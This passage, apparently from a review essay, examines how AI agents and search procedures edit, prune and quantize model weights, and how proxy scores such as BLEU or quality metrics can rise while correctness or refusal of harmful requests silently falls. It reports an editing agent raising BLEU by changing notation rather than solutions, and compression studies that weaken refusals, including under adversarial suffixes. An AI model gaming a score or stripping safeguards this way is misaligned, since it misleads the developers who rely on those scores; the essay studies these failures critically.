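All figures here are for second-order equations. The largest cut lowered correctness by 16 points on the development problems, while BLEU fell by only 0.004. That is a loss of eight equations out of 50, and the true loss may be smaller. On the two held-out sets together, the loss was about 7 points. Conventional pruning also reduced correctness much more than BLEU. When Koltcov and colleagues removed 5% of the neurons in every layer by a standard importance score, BLEU fell by 8%, from 0.461 to 0.422, but correctness fell from 88% to 58%.

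The two smaller cuts removed almost entirely different neurons. One cut mostly from the last layers and the other mostly from the first. Only 86 neurons were in both, while two random selections of the same sizes would share about 4,700. The two resulting models had similar BLEU and, on the development problems, similar correctness. Their correctness differed by 11 points on the second held-out set, which is more than chance would normally produce with 150 problems, but by only 3 points on the test set.

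The most extreme result came from a run that deleted all of layer 5, then repaired the model by fitting 88,064 of the remaining weights to reference answers. BLEU rose by 0.462 on polynomial equations and by 0.135 on separable ones. On second-order equations it fell by 0.179, and the share of correct solutions in the development set fell from 88% to zero. The acceptance rule rejected this model because it tested each type separately. BLEU rose by about 0.14 on average across the three types, so a program that scored only the average would have kept the model.

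### A score that counts the right thing

Koltcov and colleagues had the agent edit the same mathematics model for a second task, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment. The model had to choose one of seven labels, and the criterion was macro-F1. For each emotion, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of comments given that label that belong to it) and recall (the share of comments belonging to it that were given the label). Macro-F1 is the average of these seven scores. The original model gave one of the seven labels in only 39% of test cases and was right in 8.4%, which is worse than guessing.

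In all three runs, the agent's edits raised macro-F1 on the test set from 0.100 to about 0.4 or higher, and accuracy rose to between 39% and 45%. The gain came from simple classifiers that the agent had fitted to the model's internal activity and written into its weights. Ordinary regression, written into the same weights without an agent, worked about as well. Because a model that always gives a valid label has more chances to be right, a control in the first run tested whether the gain was another change of format. It made the model give a valid label every time but added no information about which label to choose. Accuracy rose to about 17%, but macro-F1 stayed at 0.101. Random changes of the same size in the same places did no better.

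Here the function improved along with the score. The procedure was much the same as before, but macro-F1 depends on correct labels, so changing the format of the answers couldn't raise it much.

Pruning for the same task went badly because Koltcov and colleagues constrained a slightly different quantity. The program checked which of the seven labels had the highest probability, even if the model would have written some other word. By that measure, a model with 21% of its MLP neurons removed was as good as the original on both held-out sets. But when it wrote its own answers, it named one of the seven emotions in only 2% of test cases.

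### The edit that stopped the loops

The best-known case of weight editing by a language model is harder to judge. Takehi and colleagues at MIT presented their experiments on weight-space programming on 2 November 2026, according to Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* and a Czech news report. In the largest experiment, GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

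Qwen repeated the same fragments of reasoning until it ran out of space. According to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news report, 93% of its answers on MATH-500 reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. As Kundu describes the experiment, Astra could run the model on a limited number of practice problems, and it traced the looping to one direction in the output of layers 15 and 19. It subtracted this direction from 64 columns of weights in each layer, which changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. Afterwards, 33.1% of answers reached the limit. Accuracy on the easier GSM8K problems rose from 13.8% to 67.1%, and the score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%.

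The whole gain on MATH-500 could come from Qwen finishing more answers, without any improvement in its mathematics. Before the edit, only 7.0% of answers ended before the limit, and 7.9% were correct, so the model must have been right nearly every time it finished, and a few cut-off answers must also have been counted as correct. After the edit, 66.9% of answers ended in time, and at most about 72% of those were correct. The answers it finished before the edit were probably to the easiest problems, so this drop in accuracy doesn't show that the edit made Qwen worse at mathematics.

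As a check, Takehi and colleagues had Astra edit Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, and found no significant improvement in mathematics. The model's errors were ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra, with no single fault that an edit could remove.

### What the replications found

Kundu repeated the Qwen experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 and got a gain at least as large. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%, depending on how often Claude could run the model. Unlike Astra's edits, these left the internal direction unchanged and acted on the output. They rescaled the final normalisation step and changed the scores of two tokens, the word "Wait" and the marker that ends the reasoning. The rescaling accounted for about a third of the mathematics gain and nearly all of the instruction-following gain. Someone running the model could probably have got these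 gains by raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. Kundu's edits didn't help Gemma either.

Other edits work too. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, three runs on mathematics all edited the same matrix in Qwen's last layer, but one changed 1,023 values, another about a million and the third nearly two million. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports that tiny edits fitted by gradient descent also stop the loops. Since such different edits help, they probably mostly correct a single fault that is easy to disrupt, rather than each improving the model's algebra in a different way.

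Critics responded within days. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a note from the Alan Turing Institute, summarises several of the objections. Pyke argued that the mathematics gain comes from stopping the loops and shrinks sharply under other sampling settings. Matthew Honnibal objected to the claim that Astra reads weights "natively", because only three of the experiments used raw weights alone. In all the language model experiments Astra also had Python, and for Qwen it could run the model as well. This objection matters for how much the result shows about understanding. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested Claude's ability to read image classifiers and found that it combined accurate arithmetic at the edges of the network with guesses based on familiar datasets. Ahmed warns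 that an edit that raises a benchmark score may come from search without understanding, but adds that the edit may still be real.

Takehi and colleagues' other experiments raise fewer doubts about the score, because it is close to the function. They gave Astra a network that drove a simulated car into a ramp and stalled. Astra changed 3.5% of its weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. Kundu had Claude fix a different network in the same way, and the share of runs in which its car reached the flag rose from 0% to 100%. If people want the car to reach the flag, a score that measures how often it does leaves little room for a gap between score and function.

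Astra also wrote whole networks from scratch. In Takehi and colleagues' test, its network for a simplified version of the game Breakout scored 517, and Goworek and colleagues' three attempts to repeat this scored 514, 550 and 307. Takehi and colleagues compared their result with a conventionally trained network that scored 25, but Goworek and colleagues think this baseline was weak, since other researchers have reported about 679 from a well-tuned version of the same training method. Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra for networks that recognise handwritten digits, a task with no obvious rules. These averaged 50% accuracy, while comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%.

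### Repair or relief

Whether Astra repaired a function or removed a symptom depends on which function the developer had in mind. If the developer wanted Qwen to answer maths problems, the original model was failing because it rarely gave an answer. The edited model finishes two thirds of the time, which repairs most of the fault, and a user would notice the improvement at once. If the intended function was mathematical ability, the rise from 7.9% to 48.1% is very weak evidence of any change in it.

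*Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology* (Sato, 2026) looks more closely at what such edits change. Claude edited the same Qwen model, which then wrote Python code to solve problems in computational biology. Sato compared four edited versions with the original in 600 pairs of responses. The number of correct responses rose from 64 to 100, counting answers rejected only for their formatting as correct. In 64 pairs, only the edited model was right. In 36 of these, the original had already computed the right value but hadn't submitted it as a correct final answer. In 13, the edited model corrected the calculation. Most of the improvement was therefore in submitting values the original had already computed, and some was in the calculation itself.

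Sato's totals also imply losses. If the edited models gave 100 correct responses and the original was wrong in 64 of those pairs, both were right in the other 36. The original was right in 64 pairs overall, so the edited model was wrong in 28 of them. Random variation between runs could explain many of these losses, as it could some of the gains.

Perhaps this line shouldn't be drawn too sharply, because ordinary training may often do the same thing. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, compared 18 language models before and after fine-tuning on 17 tasks. They found that, instead of fine-tuning in the standard way, they could train one vector per layer and add it to the model's internal state, using the same vectors for every input. Average accuracy was 74.6% with these vectors, 74.5% with a standard fine-tuning method, and 62.0% with neither.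 Vectors that don't change with the input can't contain the answer to a particular question, so they conclude that the model already had the ability and only needed to be moved into a state where it used it. If they are right, the Qwen edits are an unusually crude example of something common. There is still no reason to expect such edits to help where the underlying ability is missing, as with Gemma.

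An acceptance rule based on correct answers, such as the one in Ling and colleagues' self-editing loop, doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of improvement. To separate them, a developer could compare the original and edited models only on problems that both finish, or change the original model's sampling settings to stop it repeating itself and see how much of the gain remains.

### Gains that did not need new weights

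In March 2026, Gan and Isola's *Neural Thickets* introduced the random sampler, which scored thousands of noisy copies of a model on 200 examples of a task and had the best 50 vote on the answer to each new question. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, this raised one 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 10.8% to 63.6%. Gan and Isola drew a bold conclusion from such gains, that a large pretrained model has many task experts close enough to it for random steps to find.

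Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains, then repeated the experiment without changing the model's weights. Instead, they added random numbers to its logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens. Each "copy" had its own fixed set of numbers, so on every question one copy might be slightly more likely to use "therefore" and another "so". They kept the same selection and voting. They also tried voting on ordinary samples from the original model, without selection. The table shows accuracy for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters. USPTO is a set of chemical reactions to classify.

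| Task | Original | Voting on samples | Noise in weights | Noise in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 92.1% | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.4% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 77.7% | 80.7% | 81.3% |
| USPTO | 28.6% | 36.3% | 42.6% | 42.7% |

In these tests, the weight method had 5,000 copies to choose from and the logit method had 1,000. When both had 5,000, the two were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each did better in three of the other six.

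A short calculation shows why the methods behave alike. If *θ* stands for the weights, *ε* for random noise and *σ* for its size, then for small *σ* the logits *ℓ* are approximately

ℓ(θ + σε) ≈ ℓ(θ) + σJε

where *J* holds the slopes of the logits with respect to the weights. Whatever a small change in the weights does inside the network, it reaches the answer only as a shift in the logits, and the shifts can be made directly.

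Dufour and colleagues attribute the gains to selection, voting and variety among the answers. On strong models, voting on samples gives most of the benefit by itself, while on weaker models, removing bad copies through selection also matters. They don't rule out that experts exist near the original weights, but the scores aren't evidence of such experts if a frozen model can reach the same scores. The improvement also depends on the vote. When they averaged the weights of the copies into one model, its MATH-500 accuracy was 62.0%, slightly below the original's.

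The chemistry results contain a smaller example of a misleading score. With equal numbers of copies, adding noise to the logits gave 42.7% accuracy and adding noise to the weights gave 39.4%. The logit method led because it predicted the most common reaction type more often. On balanced accuracy, which counts every type equally, it scored 26.7% and the weight method scored 29.7%.

### Whether stronger search makes it worse

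A more powerful search is better at finding edits that raise the score without improving the function, so a common worry is that it widens the gap between the two. In the simplest case it does, but it also improves the function. Suppose that an edit's effect on the score is the sum of a useful part and an irrelevant part, both random and independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 points. The best of 10 edits will raise the score by about 3.4 points on average, of which 0.7 are useful. The best of 1,000 will raise it by about 7.2 points, of which 1.4 are useful. The user still prefers the second model because the useful gain has doubled along with the gap.

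More search does harm only if raising the score weakens the function. Koltcov and colleagues produced such a case by multiplying the first run's notation edit by different factors.

| Strength of edit | BLEU, second-order | BLEU, polynomial | Correct, second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.461 | 0.363 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.373 | 86% |
| 0.75 | 0.594 | 0.384 | 78% |
| 1 | 0.590 | 0.589 | 80% |
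| 1.25 | 0.578 | 0.938 | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.542 | 0.942 | 40% |

Up to full strength, the edit mostly changes notation. Beyond that, it damages the solutions, while BLEU on both types of equation stays well above its starting value. Where a search would stop depends on what it maximises. If it maximised BLEU on second-order equations, it would stop at a strength of 0.75, where 78% of solutions are correct. If it maximised the average of the two BLEU columns, it would stop at 1.25, where 64% are correct. In the second case, a search too weak to get past full strength would produce a better model.

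The number of candidates is a poor measure of a search's strength here. The agent found the notation trick in two or three tests, whereas random edits of the same size hardly changed BLEU, and a random sampler might have needed an enormous number of tries to find it. A proposer that chooses edits based on how the score works can find ones that raise the score without improving the function almost at once, and a limit on the number of tests would not have stopped this agent. On the emotion task, the same agent's skill produced a better classifier. A stronger search is therefore more dangerous the further its criterion is from what people want.

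The search did what it was asked to do. Koltcov and colleagues wanted higher BLEU and got it. They never told the agent to improve correctness, and they put the responsibility on whoever chooses the metric. They seem right about the blame, but accepting their argument means accepting that the third premise was false, and anyone who had relied on the score would still have been misled. A better criterion also isn't always available. For the separable equations, the correctness check could parse only 18% to 39% of the model's answers, depending on the set of problems, because many still contained an unsolved integral.

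The agent had information that the score left out. In every run, it worked out that BLEU depended on notation, and it had to finish by writing a report on how the edit worked. A developer who read that report before accepting the edit would have had a good chance of learning that the model had changed its notation.

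## Behaviours the search did not measure

The fourth premise in the argument for trusting an edited model is that behaviours the score does not measure did not change. Someone who wants a smaller model might score each candidate on encyclopedia text, but the model's users may also expect it to refuse dangerous requests, answer harmless ones, and handle rare cases. An edit can change any of these behaviours while the score stays almost the same.

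### How a rare behaviour disappears

Suppose a model chooses between two replies, refusing and answering, by comparing their scores. On harmful requests, one weight adds 4 to the score for refusing, which puts refusal ahead by 2. On every other request, the weight multiplies a zero and has no effect. The model therefore refuses a harmful request with probability

1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 88%

Without the weight, refusal scores 2 below the alternative, and its probability falls from 88% to 12%. A model that always gives the more probable reply therefore goes from refusing every harmful request to refusing none. The loss on each harmful request rises by the natural logarithm of 88/12, which is about 2. But if one in every 2,000 calibration prompts is harmful, the average loss rises by only 0.001, and a rule that tolerates a rise of 0.01 accepts the edit.

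If the calibration data contain no harmful requests, removing a weight that affects only the model's responses to such requests does not worsen the score. A greedy search that starts with the removal that worsens the score least will therefore remove this weight before one that helps slightly with ordinary text. When two edits do the same amount of damage, the acceptance rule favours the one whose damage the score does not measure.

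Weights in real models are rarely specialised for one behaviour. Every input to an ordinary language model passes through the same matrices, so an edit made for one purpose can affect other behaviours. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that pruning intended to reduce harmful replies also made safety-trained models refuse or give warnings more often, while models without safety training did so less often.

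### Searches and one-shot edits

Few researchers have run a search and then tested behaviours that it did not score. The clearest case is Su and colleagues' greedy search for low perplexity, which left Llama-3.1-8B little better than guessing on an exam. Most of the evidence on refusal comes instead from one-shot compression, in which a program applies a fixed rule once without comparing candidates. Most of the evidence on altered knowledge comes from edits calculated with a formula.

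This evidence still bears on the premise, which is about the finished model, not how it was found. If a one-shot method produces a model that keeps its score but loses its refusals, a search that found the same model would accept it. One-shot studies can't show how often this would happen in a search. A search might avoid the worst models because it tests its candidates, or find more of them because it favours damage that the score doesn't measure.

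### Refusal after quantization

Engineers often check a compressed model's quality and assume that its safety is intact too. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested this assumption on 45 versions of six models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, all quantized with one-shot methods. Of these versions, 34 use GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers, at 2 to 8 bits. The other 11 are 4-bit versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, which use calibration data to limit the damage from rounding.

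Kadadekar measured quality by coherence and by how closely answers resembled reference texts. The safety tests covered refusal, truthfulness, bias and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. In nine versions, quality either rose or fell by no more than 2 points, while refusal of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. A tenth version narrowly missed the quality limit. BERTScore, in the table, measures similarity in meaning to a reference text.

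| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.39 | −12.27 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions were among the nine. A second language model relabelled 11,470 replies. Its labels matched the first model's on 89.9% of them, and all ten versions kept their classification. The size of the loss depends on the measure. By the first model's labels, no GPTQ version changed by more than 51 points.

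The largest losses may not all come from quantization. Kadadekar ran the GGUF versions in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ versions in others, but the study has only one baseline per model, apparently from the GGUF series. Differences between the programs, such as how they format a prompt, could explain part of the change, and also why rounding the weights seemed to improve Llama's quality score by 8 points. The three GGUF versions on the list don't have this problem, and they lost 11 to 14 points. These figures are probably somewhat inflated too, because they come from the worst of 34 GGUF versions.

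Kadadekar also correlated each quality measure with each safety measure within each model. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. This suggests that a quality score is a poor guide to safety. It doesn't show that quality and safety move in opposite directions in some models, because with six models the signs would disagree in about 97% of pairings even if the two were unrelated.

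By the first language model's labels, refusal changed by less than 3 points in every GGUF version with 4 or more bits. Other researchers have reported similar results. *SafeStart* (2026) cites a study by Prasad and Pal that found weight quantization close to neutral for most models. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), Hong and colleagues found in 2024 that compression could weaken or strengthen refusals, and that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness. Quantization therefore doesn't always erode refusal, but an engineer can't tell from a quality score whether it has.

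### Refusal after pruning

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights from two chat models in one step. Their main method, Wanda, ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of its input signals on calibration data. They used two calibration sets, one of general instructions with no safety-related prompts and one of harmful requests paired with refusals. They then gave each model 100 harmful requests, with and without a suffix designed to defeat refusals, and counted how many it failed to refuse.

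| Model | Calibration data | Average accuracy on five ordinary tests | Not refused, plain | Not refused, with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | not pruned | – | 16% | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B | general instructions | 61% | 17% | 24% |
| Llama 2 7B | refusals | 60% | 17% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | not pruned | – | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | general instructions | 62% | 4% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | refusals | 61% | 1% | 4% |

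The two tests format their prompts differently, so the last two columns can't be compared with each other. On plain requests, pruning Llama 2 with Wanda made almost no difference. With the suffix, the version calibrated on general instructions failed to refuse 24% of requests, compared with 9% for the original. An engineer who tested only plain requests would have missed this increase. A program that chose between the two calibration sets by ordinary accuracy would have picked the less safe model both times, although the differences in accuracy are too small to mean much.

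Chhabra and Khalili attribute the loss to a change in the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. They measured the cosine similarity between each compressed model's refusal direction and the original model's, which is 1 when the two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. Pruned models scored 0.34 to 0.90 and quantized models at least 0.99. They conclude that this is why quantized models are safer, but they rely on earlier work for that safety difference and give no attack results for the quantized models.

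Their own results don't fit the explanation very well. In both models, pruning with refusals as calibration data changed the refusal direction more than pruning with general instructions did, yet it produced the safer model. Similarity to the original direction was 0.35 compared with 0.54 for Llama 2, and 0.73 compared with 0.90 for Llama 3. Kadadekar found a similarity above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ version, including those that had lost most of their refusals. A preserved refusal direction is therefore weak evidence that a model still refuses as it did before.

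Removing whole layers had a larger effect on small models. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between 2 and 7 layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They chose the layers in one step, picking those that least changed the data passing through them. The share of unsafe prompts the models refused fell from 66–97% to 29–51%. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that removing 10% or 20% of individual weights by size also severely weakened refusals in small models.

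### What retraining brings back

Dhoka and colleagues then retrained the pruned models, mostly on the original models' own answers. In the simplest version, they split a million training tokens evenly among six kinds of data, including harmful requests mixed with harmless ones. The table shows each score after pruning and after retraining, as a share of the original model's score.

| Model | Layers removed | Function calls | Maths | Knowledge |
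|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0%, then 88% | 7%, then 38% | 76%, then 115% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0%, then 54% | 0%, then 21% | 57%, then 67% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 5%, then 93% | 6%, then 15% | 87%, then 96% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 4%, then 97% | 2%, then 21% | 72%, then 81% |

After pruning, the models' scores collapsed on both maths and function calls, which are structured requests to other programs. Retraining mostly restored function calls, but maths recovered slowly. A developer who tested only function calls after retraining would think that three of the four models had nearly recovered. Retraining on about 4.5 million tokens raised maths to between 29% and 58% of the original score, but it also lowered SmolLM2's function-call score from 93% to 77%.

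The recovery may also be narrower than it appears in the table. The maths data came from the training portion of the same collection as the test, and Dhoka and colleagues warn that other tasks using the same abilities may not recover as well.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can also become less useful by refusing too much. "How do I kill a frozen program?" contains an alarming word but asks for nothing dangerous. Dhoka and colleagues used 100 unsafe prompts and 100 harmless ones that resemble them, and combined the results in a balanced score:

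balanced score = (share of unsafe prompts refused + share of harmless prompts answered) / 2

A model that answers everything or refuses everything gets a balanced score of 50%, so the pruned models' scores look better than they are. These models kept 75% to 85% of the original balanced scores, but only 29% to 64% of the part above 50%.

The balanced score can also stay nearly the same while both of its parts change. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones, for a score of 73%. Dhoka and colleagues retrained one pruned copy with a planner, a program that divides the training data among the six kinds to maximise the predicted scores. The planner gave no data to safety, and the retrained model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones, for a score of 72%. Even a search that scored refusal in this way would have missed the change. Retraining with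 evenly divided data mostly restored the original behaviour, including the refusal of more than half the harmless prompts.

A score that counts only unsafe replies has the opposite weakness, because it misses refusals of harmless prompts. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) compares several ways of making models safer. One eliminated unsafe replies by making the model refuse every prompt, including harmless ones. Another, which relies on long prompts, also eliminated unsafe replies, but the model refused 59.7% of harmless prompts. The study's own method, which uses beam search to choose what to prune, lowered unsafe replies to about 4% in two larger Mistral models, with a moderate rate of over-refusal and little loss of general usefulness. Search-based pruning improved safety in this case, but the search was set up to improve safety.

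### Rare cases and edited facts

Researchers noticed uneven damage in image classifiers before they studied it in chat models. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker and colleagues compared pruned classifiers with the originals. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, but the models disagreed on a small subset of images, many of them unusual or hard for people to classify too. The damage was greatest for types of image that were rare in the data, which barely affect the average. If a type makes up 0.5% of all images and accuracy on it falls from 80% to 20%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 points. The same group later found that compression could amplify existing bias against underrepresented groups, and other researchers later asked similar questions about the safety of compressed language models.

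Knowledge edits make the sharing of weights easy to see. Many editing methods treat a matrix *W* as a memory that turns a key *k*, the model's internal representation of a subject, into a value *v*, what the model recalls about it. To store a new value *v*\*, the simplest edit adds

Δ = (v\* − Wk) kᵀ / (k · k)

For the edited subject, the matrix then returns exactly *v*\*. For another subject with key *k′*, the output changes by

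Δk′ = (v\* − Wk) (k · k′) / (k · k)

If the first subject's key *k* is (1, 0) and the second's key *k′* is (0.6, 0.8), the second subject receives 60% of the change meant for the first. Only subjects whose keys are at right angles to *k* are unaffected. Practical methods reduce this spillover by penalising changes to the outputs for a large sample of other keys, but they may give less protection to knowledge unlike anything in the sample.

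*Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces EVK-Bench, a test for changes that ordinary questions might miss. The test adds random noise to some or all of the numerical vectors that represent the words of a prompt about an edited fact. It then gives the same noisy input to the original and edited models and measures the cosine similarity of their internal states at the last token. These experiments do not involve search. The table shows AlphaEdit, one of the stronger editing methods, after 1,000 edits. "Neighbouring facts" is a standard test of whether the model still answers correctly about similar subjects.

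| Model | Successful edits | Neighbouring facts before | Neighbouring facts after | Similarity on noisy prompts (100 = unchanged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.6% | 78.7% | 70.1% | 67.7 |
| GPT-J | 99.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 87.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.6% | 90.0% | 77.2% | 83.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that conventional tests may overestimate how well editing methods work. That is true of the success rate, but the conventional test of neighbouring facts also showed losses of 5 to 13 points. Noisy prompts don't correspond to real sentences, and an internal state can shift without changing any answer, so a similarity of 67.7 doesn't mean that a third of the model's knowledge has changed. EVK-Bench is better evidence that edits affect other knowledge than of how much harm they do.

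AlphaEdit is meant to prevent damage to existing knowledge by keeping its edits out of the directions that knowledge uses. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that switching this protection off at its default setting made almost no difference. A general penalty on large changes limited the damage instead. When the protection was strengthened, the model kept more of its neighbouring facts but learned fewer new ones. Yang and colleagues infer that the protected directions also contain information that new edits need, so this method can't fully separate old knowledge from new.

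Yang and colleagues' method, FisherEdit, penalises changes to each weight according to its sensitivity, estimated from how steeply the loss changes with that weight on 1,000 exam questions. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit and RECT had noticeably damaged the model's programming and its answers to graduate-level science questions. FisherEdit kept these abilities stable, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000. Large side effects are therefore avoidable, at least for the abilities that Yang and colleagues tested. Encouragingly, programming held up even though the sensitivities came from multiple-choice questions.

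A preservation score means little without the success rate of the edits. In the same comparison, the GRACE method preserved the most neighbouring facts on Llama 3 (78.1%), but only 21.8% of its edits succeeded. FisherEdit preserved 75.7%, and nearly all its edits succeeded. On Ripple, a different benchmark, FisherEdit preserved only 42.3% on an OLMo model.

### Selective damage or general damage

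An edit can stop a model from refusing by damaging something that refusing depends on, or by damaging the whole model. A criterion based on a broad test of ability would reveal general damage but could miss selective damage.

General damage explains many of the pruning results better. Dhoka and colleagues' models nearly lost the ability to do maths and call functions, while refusal was on average the second least damaged of six abilities after correction for guessing. General damage also explains Chhabra and Khalili's largest loss. When they pruned Llama 2 by removing its smallest weights, it failed to refuse 60% of plain requests, but its accuracy on ordinary tests was also about 7 points lower than when they pruned it with Wanda. Both teams detected refusals by looking for certain phrases, so a garbled reply would count as a failure to refuse even if it was useless to the person asking.

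*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by separating genuine refusals from incoherent replies. It also tests whether refusal depends on a few parts of a model that reads both images and text. With half the weights pruned, the genuine refusal rate was 32.5% after removing 30 components that had seemed critical to safety, and 32.6% after removing random components. Refusal in this model seems to be spread over many parts, so an edit would be unlikely to destroy it without affecting other abilities.

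The evidence for selective damage is narrower but harder to dismiss. Kadadekar's low-precision GGUF models refused less often while their quality scores held steady, and the two Wanda versions of Llama 2 had similar accuracy but responded very differently to the adversarial suffix. However, the quality and accuracy tests were limited, and broader tests might have revealed other losses in these models.

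A search that measures only one ability can also miss general damage to the model. After pruning, SmolLM2 kept 87% of its original score on a multiple-choice knowledge exam, but the share of function calls it got right fell from 69% to about 3%. A search that measured only the exam score and allowed a 15% loss would have accepted the pruned model.

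## Telling the search what to preserve

A developer who knows that refusals or factual knowledge matter can measure them during the search and accept or reject edits based on the results. The developer then has to decide how to combine several scores and which earlier model to use for comparison.

### Three ways to combine scores

A weighted score multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results. Constraints set a separate limit for each behaviour, and the search may improve its target only within those limits. An ordered rule ranks the behaviours and compares candidates on a lower-ranked one only when they tie on all those above it.

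Suppose a developer wants a model to give better maths answers but keep refusing harmful requests. In the table, the weighted rule counts both equally and accepts any positive total. The constraint requires a gain in maths and lets refusal fall by at most 1 point. The ordered rule puts refusal first.

| Change in maths | Change in refusal | Weighted sum | Constraint | Refusal first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
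| +6 | −5 | +1, accept | reject | reject |
| +3 | −0.5 | +2.5, accept | accept | reject |
| −4 | +0.5 | −3.5, reject | reject | accept |

Doubling the weight on refusal would turn the first edit's total into −4, but an edit that gained 11 points in maths for the same loss would still pass. With any fixed weight, a large enough gain can offset any loss.

If a constraint allows a behaviour to lose 1 point, a loss of 1 point doesn't count against an edit, but a loss of 1.1 points rules it out whatever the gain. The search will tend to use the whole allowance if that helps the target, so ten behaviours with an allowance of 1 point each could all fall by a point. Still, a developer can set a limit by asking how much loss users would tolerate, without deciding how many correct maths answers would make up for one lost refusal.

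Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, write the editing of a language model as a constrained problem:

minimise L_edit(θ) subject to d( L_cap(θ), L_cap(θ₀) ) ≤ ε

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ for the edited ones. L_edit is the error on what the edit should change, L_cap is the error on a reference set that represents the abilities to keep, and *d* measures the distance between the two models on that set. The usual alternative is a weighted score, L_edit + λ*d*. Ikram and colleagues object that λ takes a lot of tuning, and that training against a large reference set can take far more computation than the edit itself.

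A rule that compares exact scores in order of priority rarely gets past the first score, because two measured refusal rates seldom tie. The third edit in the table passes because of a half-point difference in refusal rate, which may be noise. Practical versions therefore accept any score within a set range. In Esmat and colleagues' pruning program, the computation a model requires must first fall within a range, typically from 5% below the target to 1% above it. The program then selects the most accurate of the models that qualify. If accuracy drops more than 10% from the original model's, the program switches to a more cautious strategy.

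### A reward for forgetting

Malik (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing*, used a weighted score to make a small network forget the digit 7. The editor was a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It edited one layer of a classifier of handwritten digits and received

reward = 3 × (accuracy on the other digits) − 2 × (accuracy on 7s)

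One version of the agent multiplied weights by numbers between 0 and 1, and another added or subtracted small amounts. With either version, test accuracy on 7s fell from 89.6% to almost zero, while accuracy on the other digits rose from 92.8% to 93.5%.

This is an excellent result, but the reward would have been higher for much worse edits than for no edit. The original network's reward is about 0.99. A network that never recognised a 7 and classified only 34% of the other digits correctly would score 1.02. The reward also averages over the other nine digits, so failing completely on one of them would lower it by only about 0.3.

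Malik varied the weights in the adding version, and the agent made two successive changes each time. Before editing, the network scored 92.3% on the other digits and 91.0% on 7s in the validation images used here.

| Weight on other digits | Weight on 7s | Accuracy, other digits | Accuracy, 7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 70.4% | 0% |
| 3 | −5 | 79.0% | 0% |
| 3 | −2 | 81.0% | 0% |
| 3 | −1 | 91.3% | 58.4% |
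| 10 | −2 | 92.4% | 81.2% |

None of these settings achieved both aims, but the agent did achieve them when it made only one change each time, with weights of 3 and −2. It reached 92.9% on the other digits and 0% on 7s. That network would have earned a higher reward than the others under every pair of weights in the table, so poor weights can also lead a limited search away from the model with the highest reward. The multiplying version was much less sensitive, forgetting 7s at every setting and keeping at least 91% accuracy on the other digits.

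The reward doesn't specify what the network should answer when given a 7. The stated aim of the edit was for the network to lose the information, but the reward can't show whether it has. A network that recognised every 7 but always gave some other answer would get the maximum score for forgetting.

### Losses that add up

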